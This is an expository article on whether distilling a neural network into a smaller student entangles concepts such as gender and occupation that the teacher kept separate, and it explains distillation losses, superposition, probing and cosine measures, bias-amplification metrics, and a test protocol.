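# Whether distilling a neural network into a smaller one entangles concepts the larger one kept apart

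## Distillation, concepts and entanglement

Knowledge distillation trains a small neural network (the student) to imitate a larger network that has already been trained (the teacher). Its attraction is lower cost. Leading AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

A student can come close to its teacher's average score while making fewer distinctions than the teacher. For example, suppose a model predicts people's occupations from short biographies, and most of the nurses in its training data are women. Gender then helps predict occupation, so the model can do well on average without fully separating the two concepts. A male nurse is a conflict case, meaning an input in which two attributes that usually go together do not. If the teacher labels him a nurse and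 the student labels him a surgeon, the student may have entangled gender and occupation where the teacher kept them apart.

### How a student learns from a teacher

A classifier computes a score, called a logit, for each possible answer, and a function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Ordinary training compares those probabilities with the correct label. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) instead trained the student on all of the teacher's probabilities, which they called soft targets. They argued that the probabilities a teacher gives to wrong answers carry information. A good image classifier will rarely mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is far more likely to do that than to mistake it for a carrot, and the label "BMW" alone doesn't show which mistake is more likely.

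A confident teacher gives its wrong answers probabilities so close to zero that they hardly affect training. Hinton and colleagues therefore divided every logit $z_i$ by a temperature $T$ before applying the softmax:

$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Suppose, as an invented example, that the teacher gives the male nurse's biography logits of 6 for nurse, 3 for surgeon and −2 for carpenter. At $T=1$ the probabilities are about 95%, 5% and 0.03%. At $T=4$ they are 62%, 29% and 8%. The ranking stays the same, but the student gets a strong signal about how the teacher relates the three occupations. If the teacher gives a surgeon logit of only 1 to an otherwise identical biography of a woman, the soft targets reflect that difference too. The student can then learn a link between gender and occupation even if the teacher classifies both biographies correctly.

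The usual training loss mixes the true label with the teacher's probabilities. Writing $p$ for the teacher's probabilities, $q$ for the student's, $y$ for the true label and $\lambda$ for a weight between 0 and 1,

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y, q^{(1)}\big) + \lambda\, T^2\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p^{(T)} \,\|\, q^{(T)}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

CE is the cross-entropy, the standard penalty for giving the correct label a low probability. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions agree and large when the student gives almost no probability to an answer to which the teacher gives a high probability. The factor $T^2$ compensates for the training signal from soft targets, which shrinks roughly as $1/T^2$. Hinton and colleagues wrote the second term as a cross-entropy rather than a divergence, but this does not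 change the result. As Song and Zheng (2026) point out in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, the two differ only by the entropy of the teacher's distribution, which does not depend on the student.

Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A teacher with two hidden layers of 1,200 units made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network with 800 units per layer made 146 errors when trained alone and 74 when it also matched the teacher's soft targets at a temperature of 20. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of distillation, because the small network trained alone had no protection against overfitting, whereas the teacher had several kinds.

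In the same experiments, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after they corrected one number, the bias term for that class. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the teacher's probabilities on other digits. A student could presumably also learn an association this way, from examples that do not display it. When the researchers shrank the student to 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked better than higher ones. Lower temperatures put less weight on answers to which the teacher assigns very low probability, so a student that is much too small seems to do best when it ignores part of the information in the teacher's outputs.

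The same scheme works for language models, because at each step they assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A variant that needs less computation trains the student on text generated by the teacher. Kim and Rush (2016) introduced it for machine translation in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*. They trained a teacher, had it translate the whole training set, and trained the student on those translations as if they were correct. The student is not trained on the probabilities behind the text. Kim and Rush used the most probable translation that a search of the teacher's outputs could find. For German to English, such a translation held on average only 1.3% of the teacher's total probability.

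That loss of information could matter for conflict cases. For example, a teacher might assign "she" a 70% probability and "he" 30% when continuing a sentence about a nurse. If the teacher always writes its most probable continuation, the student's training text will contain no male nurses. Text sampled at random from the teacher's probabilities would keep the 70 to 30 split.

Which variant of distillation is possible often depends on access to the teacher. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, explains that a company distilling its own model can train the student on the teacher's inner activations, while outsiders who copy a model covertly often have only its outputs. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) describes the methods that use those activations. Some train chosen hidden layers of the student to match the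 teacher's, and others match only how examples lie relative to one another. In what Song and Zheng call on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher gives guidance throughout it, including after the student's own mistakes.

Much of the evidence on compression and entanglement comes from two other compression methods, pruning and quantization. Pruning removes parameters that contribute little to the output. Quantization stores parameters less precisely, using 8, 4 or even 2 bits per number instead of 16 or 32 (*Large Language Model Deployment on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices*, 2026).

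Quantization and pruning do not necessarily reduce a network's width, the number of dimensions in its hidden layer. Quantization keeps every dimension, as does pruning that deletes scattered single weights. Pruning makes the layer narrower only when it removes whole units. A distilled student is often narrower than its teacher from the start. Developers also combine the methods, and von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UniComp*, describe a common procedure of pruning the teacher and then distilling the original into the pruned copy. A finding about one method may not hold for another. In research on speech models reviewed in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026), distillation increased gender bias and decreased age bias, while a form of pruning that removes whole rows of weights reduced bias.

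### Concepts inside a network

Each hidden layer turns an input into a list of numbers, its activations, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, and researchers usually take it to be a direction in that space. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) give the example of gender. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman" gives a direction along which many other words differ by gender. They treat the idea that features are directions as a well-supported hypothesis.

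Researchers test whether a layer contains a concept by training a probe, a simple classifier that takes the layer's activations as input. For example, Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, trained probes on the hidden states of a teacher and its students to distinguish 2,000 passages of legal text from 2,000 other passages. They did the same for five other concepts, including French and computer code. High accuracy means that the layer contains the information, but not necessarily that the model uses it.

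Networks appear to represent many more features than they have dimensions. They can do this because most features are rarely active. Few sentences mention nursing, for example, and fewer mention both nursing and medieval law. A network can therefore give these two features slightly overlapping directions, and the overlap causes problems only on rare inputs. This arrangement, called superposition, leads to interference, in which one active feature produces what looks like faint activity in another. Later layers can filter out small amounts of interference. A narrower network has fewer dimensions for the same features, so one might expect a student to confuse them more than its teacher does.

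### Where entanglement appears and what happens to a concept

Entanglement is any failure to keep two concepts separate. It is easiest to see in a model's outputs, such as when the model assigns a male nurse the wrong occupation or calls a nurse of unstated gender "she". It can also occur in the feature directions, if those for "woman" and "nurse" overlap, or in single neurons, if one neuron responds to both concepts.

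These need not occur together. Elhage and colleagues report that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which is unavoidable under superposition because the layer represents more features than it has neurons. A shared neuron is therefore weak evidence of confusion, since the two concepts may still have distinct directions across the whole layer. Overlapping directions are a more serious sign, but the outputs may be fine if later layers filter out the interference. Outputs can also mix concepts that have distinct directions. For example, a student whose hidden layer separates gender from occupation may still use gender to guess occupation because gender was a good predictor in its training data.

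A smaller model may drop a concept altogether. Sarkar and Deka argue that a student below a certain width has to lose features, starting with the ones that matter least to its predictions. Whether this causes entanglement depends on which features it loses. If the student loses gender altogether, gender cannot affect its predictions of occupation, but if it keeps gender and loses the finer evidence of what nurses do at work, those predictions will depend more heavily on gender.

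The concept may instead survive with more interference. If "woman" and "nurse" overlap more in the student than in the teacher, each mention of nursing pushes the reading of gender slightly towards female. This is an error when the nurse is a man, but training does little to correct it because most nurses are women and the push does no harm in their case.

In merging, the strongest form of entanglement, the model keeps what two concepts have in common and loses what distinguishes them. Elhage and colleagues found that when two features tended to occur together and a very small network had room for only one, the network stored their sum and discarded their difference. In the running example, the student would have a single feature that is fully active for a female nurse and half active for both a male nurse and a woman in another job. Because the feature would be equally active for the last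 two, no probe on that layer could distinguish them unless another feature carried the missing information. Interference only blurs the distinction, so a better-trained final layer might recover it.

### Three questions in one phrase

To say that distillation "creates entanglements the teacher lacked" is to answer three questions at once, and the answers can differ.

Testing whether the student is more entangled than the teacher requires only the two models and a set of conflict cases. If the teacher mislabeled 4% of male nurses and the student 9% (invented figures), the student would be more entangled, but this wouldn't show that distillation was responsible.

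To test whether any model of that size would be as entangled, one needs a from-scratch control, which is a model of the student's size and design trained on the same data without the teacher. If the control mislabels 12% of male nurses, its small size, or some other difference between the control and the teacher, is enough to explain the student's deficit.

Comparing the student with the control shows whether imitating the teacher made the student better or worse than it would otherwise have been. The student mislabelled 9% and the control 12%, so imitation helped, even though the student is still worse than its teacher. If the control had mislabelled only 5%, imitation would have made the student worse.

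Imitation changes what a network of fixed size represents. In *What Do Students Learn?*, Kang and Kim (2026) compared large teacher image classifiers with small distilled students and small controls. The students shared 170 features with the teachers, while the controls shared only 96. The students also used fewer features per image than the controls, about 60 against 71, and had fewer features that occur in only a handful of images. Kang and Kim regard those rare features as mostly noise, and the students were indeed more accurate. But a feature that matters only for male nurses would also be rare, so a gain in average accuracy doesn't show how well the students handle the conflict cases.

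Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022), in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, found a case in which distillation did harm even though the student was the same size as the teacher. They trained a network to classify gender from photographs of faces, using data chosen so that it performed about equally well across racial groups. They then trained a network of the same design to imitate a teacher, also of that design, that was more accurate overall but relatively poor on one group. The student's overall accuracy rose, but that group gained less than the others, and the student became unfair in the same way as its teacher. Distillation gave the student this unfairness, but the teacher already had it, so the case doesn't show distillation creating an entanglement that the teacher lacked.

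There is also a theoretical reason to expect a smaller effect. In *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation*, Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026) proved that distillation speeds up training for some simple models, and they argue that this is its benefit, rather than a better final model. If that holds for deep networks, part of any gap between a student and its control may exist only because the control had not finished training.

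## Choosing comparisons and measures

Along with the teacher, the small student and a small control trained from scratch, a fair test needs a student with the teacher's size and design. These four models cover every combination of two sizes and two kinds of training, so a tester can separate the effect of shrinking a network from the effect of training it to imitate another.

### Four models and their differences

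The invented error rates below extend the male nurse example. A weaker model makes more mistakes on everyone, so the last column shows the error rate on male nurses minus the rate on female nurses.

| Model | Size | Learned from | Female nurses mislabeled | Male nurses mislabeled | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Large | True labels | 1% | 4% | 3 |
| Same-size student | Large | Teacher | 1% | 5% | 4 |
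| From-scratch control | Small | True labels | 6% | 12% | 6 |
| Distilled student | Small | Teacher | 3% | 9% | 6 |

- **Is the student more entangled than the teacher?** Yes. Its gap is 6 points and the teacher's is 3.
- **Would any model of that size be as entangled?** Apparently. The control has the same gap of 6 points without ever having seen the teacher.
- **Did imitation make the student better or worse?** It mislabels fewer male nurses than the control, 9% against 12%, but the gap is the same. Imitation made it a better classifier overall without making it less dependent on gender.

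The same-size student isolates the effect of imitation from the effect of shrinking the network. Here imitation adds only one point to the gap. If it had added three, imitation alone would be enough to explain the smaller student's deficit.

Ranking these models by the ratio of their error rates, rather than the difference, would change their order. The teacher mislabels male nurses four times as often as female nurses, and the control does so only twice as often. Differences are usually safer because ratios become large whenever a model makes almost no errors on the easy cases, but the tester should choose between the two measures before seeing any results.

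Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024), in *What's Left After Distillation?*, compared three of the four models on HateXplain, a collection of social media posts labeled for hateful and offensive language. They measured how unevenly each model treated posts about different groups using the equalized odds difference, which is the larger of two gaps between groups, one in how often the model flags toxic posts and the other in how often it flags harmless ones. For gender, the difference was 1.6 percentage points in the teacher and 4.8 in the control. In the distilled student, it fell from 4.4 at a temperature of 1 to 1.3 at a temperature of 9. Imitation at a high temperature removed the small model's whole deficit, although the student's accuracy (73.7%) was hardly better than the control's (73.3%). Without a same-size student, we can't tell whether high temperatures would have made a large model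 fairer too.

A student's accuracy can also improve even when it solves problems differently from the teacher. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) found in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* that distillation raised the average performance of small language models on reasoning tasks by up to 10% but did not always preserve the teacher's reasoning.

### Separating the teacher's knowledge from the training method

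A student may beat its control simply because soft targets discourage overconfidence, which can improve a model regardless of what the teacher has learned. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, tested this with what they call random control distillation. They kept the distillation loss but replaced the teacher's probabilities with a uniform distribution, which gives each of $K$ possible answers a target of $1/K$.

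On SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers, models trained with the uniform targets were the most accurate, at 95.7%, compared with 95.4% for distillation from a real teacher and 95.2% for training on labels alone. In a small language model, the real teacher did better than uniform targets, so which works better depends on the task. If uniform targets closed the gap between male and female nurses as much as the teacher's targets did, the teacher's knowledge of nurses would not explain the improvement.

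Mason-Williams and colleagues also measured which of the teacher's answers the student adopts. Let $A_{\text{correct}}$ be the share of inputs on which a model gives the teacher's answer, among those the teacher gets right, and $A_{\text{incorrect}}$ the same share among those it gets wrong. For a student $S$ and a control $C$,

$$\Delta_{\text{correct}} = A_{\text{correct}}(S) - A_{\text{correct}}(C), \qquad \Delta_{\text{incorrect}} = A_{\text{incorrect}}(S) - A_{\text{incorrect}}(C)$$

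In a language model half as wide as its teacher, distillation raised agreement with the teacher's correct answers by at most 1.9 percentage points and agreement with the teacher's errors by as much as 6.3. A tester should therefore sort the conflict cases by whether the teacher gets them right. A student that fails where its teacher fails may have copied the error, so only the cases the teacher gets right can reveal an entanglement the teacher lacked.

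Even those cases need a baseline, because no two networks make the same mistakes. When Mason-Williams and colleagues retrained the SVHN teacher with the data in a different order, the new teacher was equally accurate but disagreed with the original on 4.5% of the test images. A second teacher would also misclassify some of the male nurses that the first teacher classified correctly and the student did not.

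### Why one run of each model is not enough

Mason-Williams and colleagues trained three teachers with different random seeds, and ten students per teacher in each condition. Students and controls with the same seed started from the same weights and trained on the data in the same order, so the researchers could compare them in pairs. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the paired differences by size and checks whether they mostly have the same sign.

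The three SVHN teachers had almost the same accuracy, between 94.7% and 95.2%, but they led to different conclusions. Students of one teacher became measurably more like it under most settings. Students of another showed no such effect at two of the three weights on the teacher's signal. A study with a single teacher could have reported either result.

Measures of bias tend to vary more between seeds than accuracy does. In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) trained three image classifier designs five times each. The designs ranked consistently on a standard accuracy measure, but their confidence intervals for bias amplification overlapped too much to rank them.

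Testing many concepts also makes some differences look significant by chance. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou compared accuracy on each of the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard image collection, over five runs. At a temperature of 10, the distilled student differed significantly from the control on 408 classes and from the teacher on 86. At their threshold of 5%, about 50 classes would differ significantly by chance even if nothing had changed, so the 86 are much weaker evidence than the 408. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which Mason-Williams and colleagues applied to their tests, limits the expected share of significant results that are false.

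More seeds cannot make up for a small test set. If the test set has 200 male nurses, a difference between error rates of 9% and 12% about equals its standard error. With 1,000, the same difference is a little over twice its standard error.

### Measuring entanglement in the outputs

Bias amplification compares a model's predictions with the true labels. For an attribute $A$ that is more common in a group $I$, Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023), in *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, define it as

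$$BA = \frac{N(\hat{A}=1, I=1)}{N(\hat{A}=1)} - \frac{N(A=1, I=1)}{N(A=1)}$$

where $N$ counts test examples and $\hat{A}$ is the predicted attribute. Suppose that 90 of 100 nurses are women and that a student labels 95 people as nurses, 88 of them women (invented numbers). Its bias amplification is $88/95 - 90/100$, or about 0.03.

Wang and Russakovsky instead ask how often the model predicts a task label $t$, such as an occupation, for members of a group $a$:

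$$\text{BiasAmp}_{A \to T} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}||\mathcal{T}|} \sum_{a,t} \big[ y_{at}\Delta_{at} - (1-y_{at})\Delta_{at} \big], \qquad \Delta_{at} = P(\hat{T}_t=1 \mid A_a=1) - P(T_t=1 \mid A_a=1)$$

Here $y_{at}$ is 1 if the group and the label occur together more often than expected by chance, and 0 otherwise. A companion score, $\text{BiasAmp}_{T \to A}$, swaps the roles of group and label to measure whether the task biases predictions of the group. On an earlier score, an image classifier appeared to exaggerate the link between men and keyboards. Wang and Russakovsky measured each direction separately and found that the classifier predicted too few keyboards in pictures of men but too many men in pictures of keyboards, so the exaggeration came from its recognition of gender.

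Scores of this kind depend on the threshold above which a model's output counts as "yes". The same classifier predicted "man" too often. When Wang and Russakovsky adjusted its threshold so that it predicted the right number of men, the earlier score fell from 0.040 to 0.001. A student and a teacher with different thresholds could therefore differ in bias amplification even if they rank every example identically.

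The scores also need true labels, which open-ended text lacks. Wang and Russakovsky had a language model fill in pronouns for people in various occupations. The model's amplification was 0.14 when they treated equal use of "he" and "she" as the truth, 0.04 when they used frequencies in Wikipedia, and −0.13 when they used US employment figures. A tester can avoid this choice by comparing the student directly with the teacher, but errors for different occupations may still cancel out in the average.

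Balanced test sets also make amplification harder to measure. If half of the nurses are men, for example, the labels contain no link between gender and occupation to amplify. *DPA* (2024) proposes a new score for this situation and states that no earlier score could measure both increases and decreases in directional bias on balanced data. Plain error rates are simpler for a balanced set of conflict cases.

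Label interdependence does not require the tester to name a group in advance. Iofinova and colleagues fit a linear regression that predicts each of a model's outputs from its other outputs, and report the share of variance it explains:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (\hat{a}_i - \tilde{a}_i)^2}{\sum_i (\hat{a}_i - \bar{a})^2}$$

In this formula, $\hat{a}_i$ is the model's output for attribute $a$ on example $i$, $\tilde{a}_i$ is the regression's estimate of that output, and $\bar{a}$ is the mean output. The average $R^2$ rose from 0.31 to 0.36 in their most heavily pruned face classifiers. As they point out, a high $R^2$ does not mean that the model uses one attribute to infer another. Real attributes are also correlated, so the tester should calculate the same $R^2$ for the true labels. Random errors weaken correlations, so a student that makes more of them than its teacher may have a lower $R^2$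 without separating concepts any better.

### Why ordinary probe accuracy misses merging

Suppose a data set contains equal numbers of nurses and surgeons, and of women and men, and 90% of the people in it are female nurses or male surgeons. If gender is coded as +1 for women and −1 for men, and occupation as +1 for nurses and −1 for surgeons, a student that has merged the two concepts stores only their sum.

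For a female nurse the sum is 2 and for a male surgeon it is −2, so a probe can read both attributes correctly. For a male nurse and for a female surgeon it is 0, and the probe can only guess. Its accuracy on either attribute is

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.95$$

The merged student's accuracy on the conflict cases alone is 50%, no better than chance, even though its overall accuracy of 95% makes the concept look well preserved. The stronger the original correlation between the attributes, the harder the merging is to detect from overall accuracy. If the attributes agreed in 99% of cases, the merged student would reach 99.5%.

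Conflict cases, here female surgeons and male nurses, also distinguish merging from loss. If the student had kept gender and dropped occupation, a probe could still identify the occupation in 90% of cases by calling every woman a nurse and every man a surgeon, but it would get every conflict case wrong. Overall accuracy would be 100% if the student stored the two concepts separately, 95% if it merged them and 90% if it lost occupation. Accuracy on conflict cases would be 100%, 50% and 0%, respectively.

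The test needs equal numbers of male nurses and female surgeons. A probe that labels every doubtful case a nurse would get a perfect score on male nurses alone, even though it gets all the female surgeons wrong.

A probe may also score poorly because it learned from ordinary data to rely on gender, even though the layer contains better evidence. To check this, the tester can train another probe only on conflict cases, to distinguish male nurses from female surgeons. Gender and occupation are equally informative in these cases, so success shows that the layer has not merged the two, but it doesn't show which one the layer kept. If this probe also scores about 50% on new examples, the layer has probably lost the distinction, at least in any form a linear probe can read.

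### Comparing concept directions

The cosine between two concept directions $u$ and $v$ measures their overlap:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

It is 0 for perpendicular directions, 1 for identical ones and −1 for opposite ones. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, turned it into an entanglement measure for a feature $i$ by taking its largest overlap with any other feature:

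$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

where every $v$ has length 1. They use the absolute value because opposite directions are entangled as well: a reading of one determines the reading of the other. In a tiny language model with 12 features in four dimensions, the measure was about 0.8 for most features. It was higher for features that were rare in the training data, and it dropped as the researchers added examples of them. The measure depends on which features the tester includes, since each addition can only raise the maximum. Teacher and student therefore need the same list.

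How the tester finds the directions matters as much. A common method subtracts the average activation without a concept from the average activation with it. A network might store gender and occupation on perpendicular directions of equal strength. If the tester applies the method to the data set in which the two agree in 90% of cases, the "gender" direction includes a large share of occupation, because most of the women are nurses, and the "occupation" direction includes just as much gender. The cosine between these measured directions is 0.98, although the network has not entangled the concepts; with balanced data it would be 0.

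Width affects the cosine too. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) shows that the cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions typically has size $1/\sqrt{d}$. If the space is rotated so that one direction lies along the first axis, their cosine is the first coordinate of the other, taken as a vector of length 1. The squared coordinates of such a vector add up to 1, so each averages $1/d$, and a typical coordinate has size $1/\sqrt{d}$. The typical cosine between unrelated directions is therefore 0.016 at a width of 4,096 and 0.031 at a width of 1,024.

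By chance alone, the typical cosine between two features would rise from 0.016 in a teacher to 0.031 in a student a quarter as wide. A cosine of 0.06 is therefore nearly four times the chance level in the teacher but only about twice that level in the student. Dividing each cosine by $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the network's width, shows whether an overlap exceeds chance. The raw cosine still matters because it determines how much one feature disturbs the reading of the other.

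Real networks do not spread their activations evenly in all directions, so even the corrected baseline may be too low. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) reports average cosines between activations far above the random level in models of text and other data. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) traces much of the similarity between words in language models to a few "rogue" dimensions that dominate the cosine. A better baseline is the cosine between directions for unrelated concepts, measured in the same layer of the same model.

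The Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) uses cosines to measure stereotypes. May, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, put names and other words into nearly empty sentences such as "This is Katie." and compared the resulting vectors. Let $X$ and $Y$ be sentences with male and female names, and $A$ and $B$ sentences about careers and family. For each sentence $w$ with a name,

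$$s(w,A,B) = \operatorname{mean}_{a \in A}\cos(w,a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b \in B}\cos(w,b)$$

and the effect size is

$$d = \frac{\bar{s}_X - \bar{s}_Y}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar{s}_X$ and $\bar{s}_Y$ are the average scores for the male and the female names, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores for all the names together.

A positive $d$ means that the model associates careers more with men than with women. Because $d$ is divided by the standard deviation, it stays the same if every cosine shrinks by half. This makes models of different widths easier to compare but hides the absolute size of the association.

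May and colleagues warn that SEAT can detect bias but cannot show its absence. The language model BERT had an effect size of 0.08 on the career test, compared with 1.74 for simple averages of word vectors. But BERT's results were erratic. They were highly significant on a test linking gender to mathematics and art, but not on a nearly identical test with science in place of mathematics. So a student that scores lower than its teacher may just respond differently to the template sentences.

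### Changing one concept and measuring another

To find out whether later layers filter out the interference between overlapping directions, a tester can change concept A inside the network and measure what happens to concept B. If $h$ is the activation vector and $v_A$ the direction of A with length 1, then steering and erasing replace $h$ with

$$h_{\text{steer}} = h + \alpha v_A, \qquad h_{\text{erase}} = h - (v_A \cdot h)\,v_A$$

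Steering adds a chosen amount $\alpha$ of concept A, and erasing removes whatever lies along A's direction. The side effect on concept B is the change in the model's score for B divided by the change in its score for A. In an invented example, if steering towards "woman" raises the score for "woman" by 10 points and for "nurse" by 2, the side effect on "nurse" is 0.2.

Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, found their directions by averaging the differences between 100 pairs of inputs that differed only in the concept of interest. Such pairs avoid the problem of correlated data. They then tried a range of steering strengths, up to the point where the text or images broke down. The same strength $\alpha$ may be mild in one model and destructive in another, so a fair comparison sets $\alpha$ separately for each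 model so that A changes equally in both. Steering along a random direction at the same strength shows how much of the change in B is general damage.

The relevant question is whether a side effect is larger in the student than in the teacher, because a side effect alone isn't always an error. In one of Zeng and colleagues' experiments, a direction for formal language also made a model draw people in more formal clothes, which is a reasonable connection.

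The absence of a side effect is weaker evidence than the presence of one, because the network may also store the concept in other directions, or the average direction may fit few individual inputs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) checks the fit by calculating the cosine between the average direction and the difference within each pair. If those cosines are low, steering along the average is a poor test of how the network handles the concept.

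### A minimal test protocol

1. Choose the concept pairs, the error measure and the decision thresholds before training. Include some unrelated pairs as a baseline.
2. Collect about 1,000 conflict cases of each kind, such as male nurses and female surgeons, and as many ordinary cases.
3. Train at least three teachers. With at least five seeds each, train distilled students, same-size students, from-scratch controls and students with uniform targets. Use the same data for all of them and continue until they stop improving, since distillation may only speed up training.
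4. Compare the gap between conflict and ordinary errors across the models, pairing runs by seed and correcting for the number of concept pairs. Repeat the comparison on the conflict cases that the teacher gets right, using a second teacher to estimate how many of them any retrained model would lose.
5. Train probes on balanced data and report their accuracy on conflict cases separately.
6. Where the student does worse, compare the concept directions with those of unrelated pairs, then steer one concept and measure the other.

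## Estimating how much overlap a narrower student must accept

A student whose hidden layer is a quarter as wide as its teacher's has a quarter as many dimensions to represent the same features. Before training the student, a tester can estimate how much more those features will overlap and whether some will be lost. These estimates apply to unrelated features, such as nursing and medieval law, that become active independently. Related features, such as gender and occupation, behave differently because a network can save space by storing what they share.

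### How sparsity makes room for extra features

Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in a network small enough to inspect completely. Its input $x$ lists the values of $n$ features. Each value is usually zero and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a hidden layer $h$ of width $m$, which is smaller than $n$, and then tries to reconstruct it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad y = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

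The direction of feature $i$ is $W_i$, the $i$-th column of $W$. To read the feature back, the network takes the dot product of $h$ with that direction, adds a bias $b_i$ and applies the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero. Written out for one feature,

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\|W_i\|^2 x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (W_i \cdot W_j)\, x_j + b_i\Big)$$

The first term is the signal, and the sum is the interference from other features. Training minimizes the squared difference between $y$ and $x$, with more weight on the more important features.

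Without the ReLU, the network does best by giving one dimension to each of the $m$ most important features and ignoring the rest. The ReLU makes it worthwhile for features to share a dimension. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two features share one dimension and each is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. The network stores them in opposite directions, so $h = x_1 - x_2$. If only the first is active, $h = 1$, and the two readings are $\mathrm{ReLU}(1) = 1$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-1) = 0$, both correct. The same works for the second feature. The network fails only when both are active, because they cancel out and both readings are 0.

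If two features are active independently, each with probability $p$, both are active at once with probability $p^2$. When they share a dimension, this produces two errors, so the expected number of errors is $2p^2$. Storing one feature perfectly and dropping the other gives $p$ expected errors. If each feature is active 1% of the time, sharing gives 0.0002 expected errors and dropping gives 0.01, or fifty times as many.

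In this example, no linear function of $h$ explains more than half of the variance of either feature, however rare the features are. A linear probe can therefore score poorly on a feature that the network's own ReLU recovers almost perfectly.

Elhage and colleagues trained such a network to store five features in two dimensions. When all the features were always active, it stored the two most important at right angles and left out the other three. When each was inactive 80% of the time, it stored four, as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, with directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Neighboring directions overlap positively, so the ReLU alone can't remove their interference. The network learned a slightly negative bias that subtracts the interference, along with part of every true activation. Larger weights can make up for this loss in strong activations, but the bias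 removes weak ones along with the interference.

### The smallest possible average overlap

Once features outnumber dimensions, some of them have to overlap, and there is a lower limit on how much they overlap on average. Suppose a layer of width $m$ stores $r$ features, with $r$ greater than $m$ and every direction of length 1. The matrix $G = W^\top W$ contains the dot product of every pair. Shi and colleagues outline a short proof:

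1. Each direction's dot product with itself is 1, so the diagonal of $G$ adds up to $r$. The eigenvalues of $G$ have the same sum.
2. The directions lie in $m$ dimensions, so at most $m$ eigenvalues differ from zero. Their squares add up to the least when all $m$ are equal to $r/m$, which gives $m(r/m)^2 = r^2/m$.
3. The squared eigenvalues have the same sum as the squared entries of $G$, so those entries add up to at least $r^2/m$.
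4. The diagonal accounts for $r$ of this. The other $r(r-1)$ entries share at least $r^2/m - r = r(r-m)/m$.

Dividing by the number of entries gives the Welch bound on the average squared overlap:

$$\overline{(w_i \cdot w_j)^2} \;\geq\; \frac{r-m}{m(r-1)}$$

When features greatly outnumber dimensions, the bound is close to $1/m$, which is also the average overlap for random directions. Training can therefore hardly reduce the average below this level. It can only influence which features overlap and whether the interference is positive or negative.

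The table shows what happens when the width falls from 4,096 to 1,024. The typical overlap is the square root of the bound.

| Features stored | Typical overlap at width 4,096 | Typical overlap at width 1,024 | Increase in squared overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.007 | 0.028 | 17.6 times |
| 20,000 | 0.014 | 0.030 | 4.8 times |
| 100,000 | 0.015 | 0.031 | 4.1 times |

Cutting the width to a quarter therefore raises the squared overlap at least fourfold and the typical overlap at least twofold. The increase is largest when the teacher has only slightly more features than dimensions, because such a teacher starts with almost no overlap.

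Small overlaps matter because they add up. If $E$ other features are active with a strength of 1, and each is equally likely to interfere positively or negatively, the typical size of their total interference at width $m$ is $\sqrt{E/m}$. With 50 other features active, this is 0.11 for a teacher of width 4,096 and 0.22 for a student of width 1,024, compared with 1 for a true activation. To keep interference at the teacher's level, the student could have only about 12 other features active at once.

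As width shrinks, large overlaps become more common much faster than the average overlap rises. A set of 100,000 random directions contains about 5 billion pairs. At a width of 4,096, roughly one of those pairs overlaps by more than 0.1. At 1,024, about 7 million pairs do, so each direction has about 140 such overlaps. A tester who checks a few pairs of unrelated concepts could easily miss all of these large overlaps.

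### How the loss changes with width

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) tested whether more overlap means a higher loss in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. They trained the toy model with 10,240 features at widths $m$ from 8 to 1,024 and adjusted a training setting to control how many features it stored. When it stored only the most frequent features, the loss depended on how often the missing ones occurred. When it stored all of them, the loss fell roughly as $1/m$, as expected if the error is proportional to the squared overlap. This held for three distributions of feature frequency, with fitted exponents between 0.89 and 1.01.

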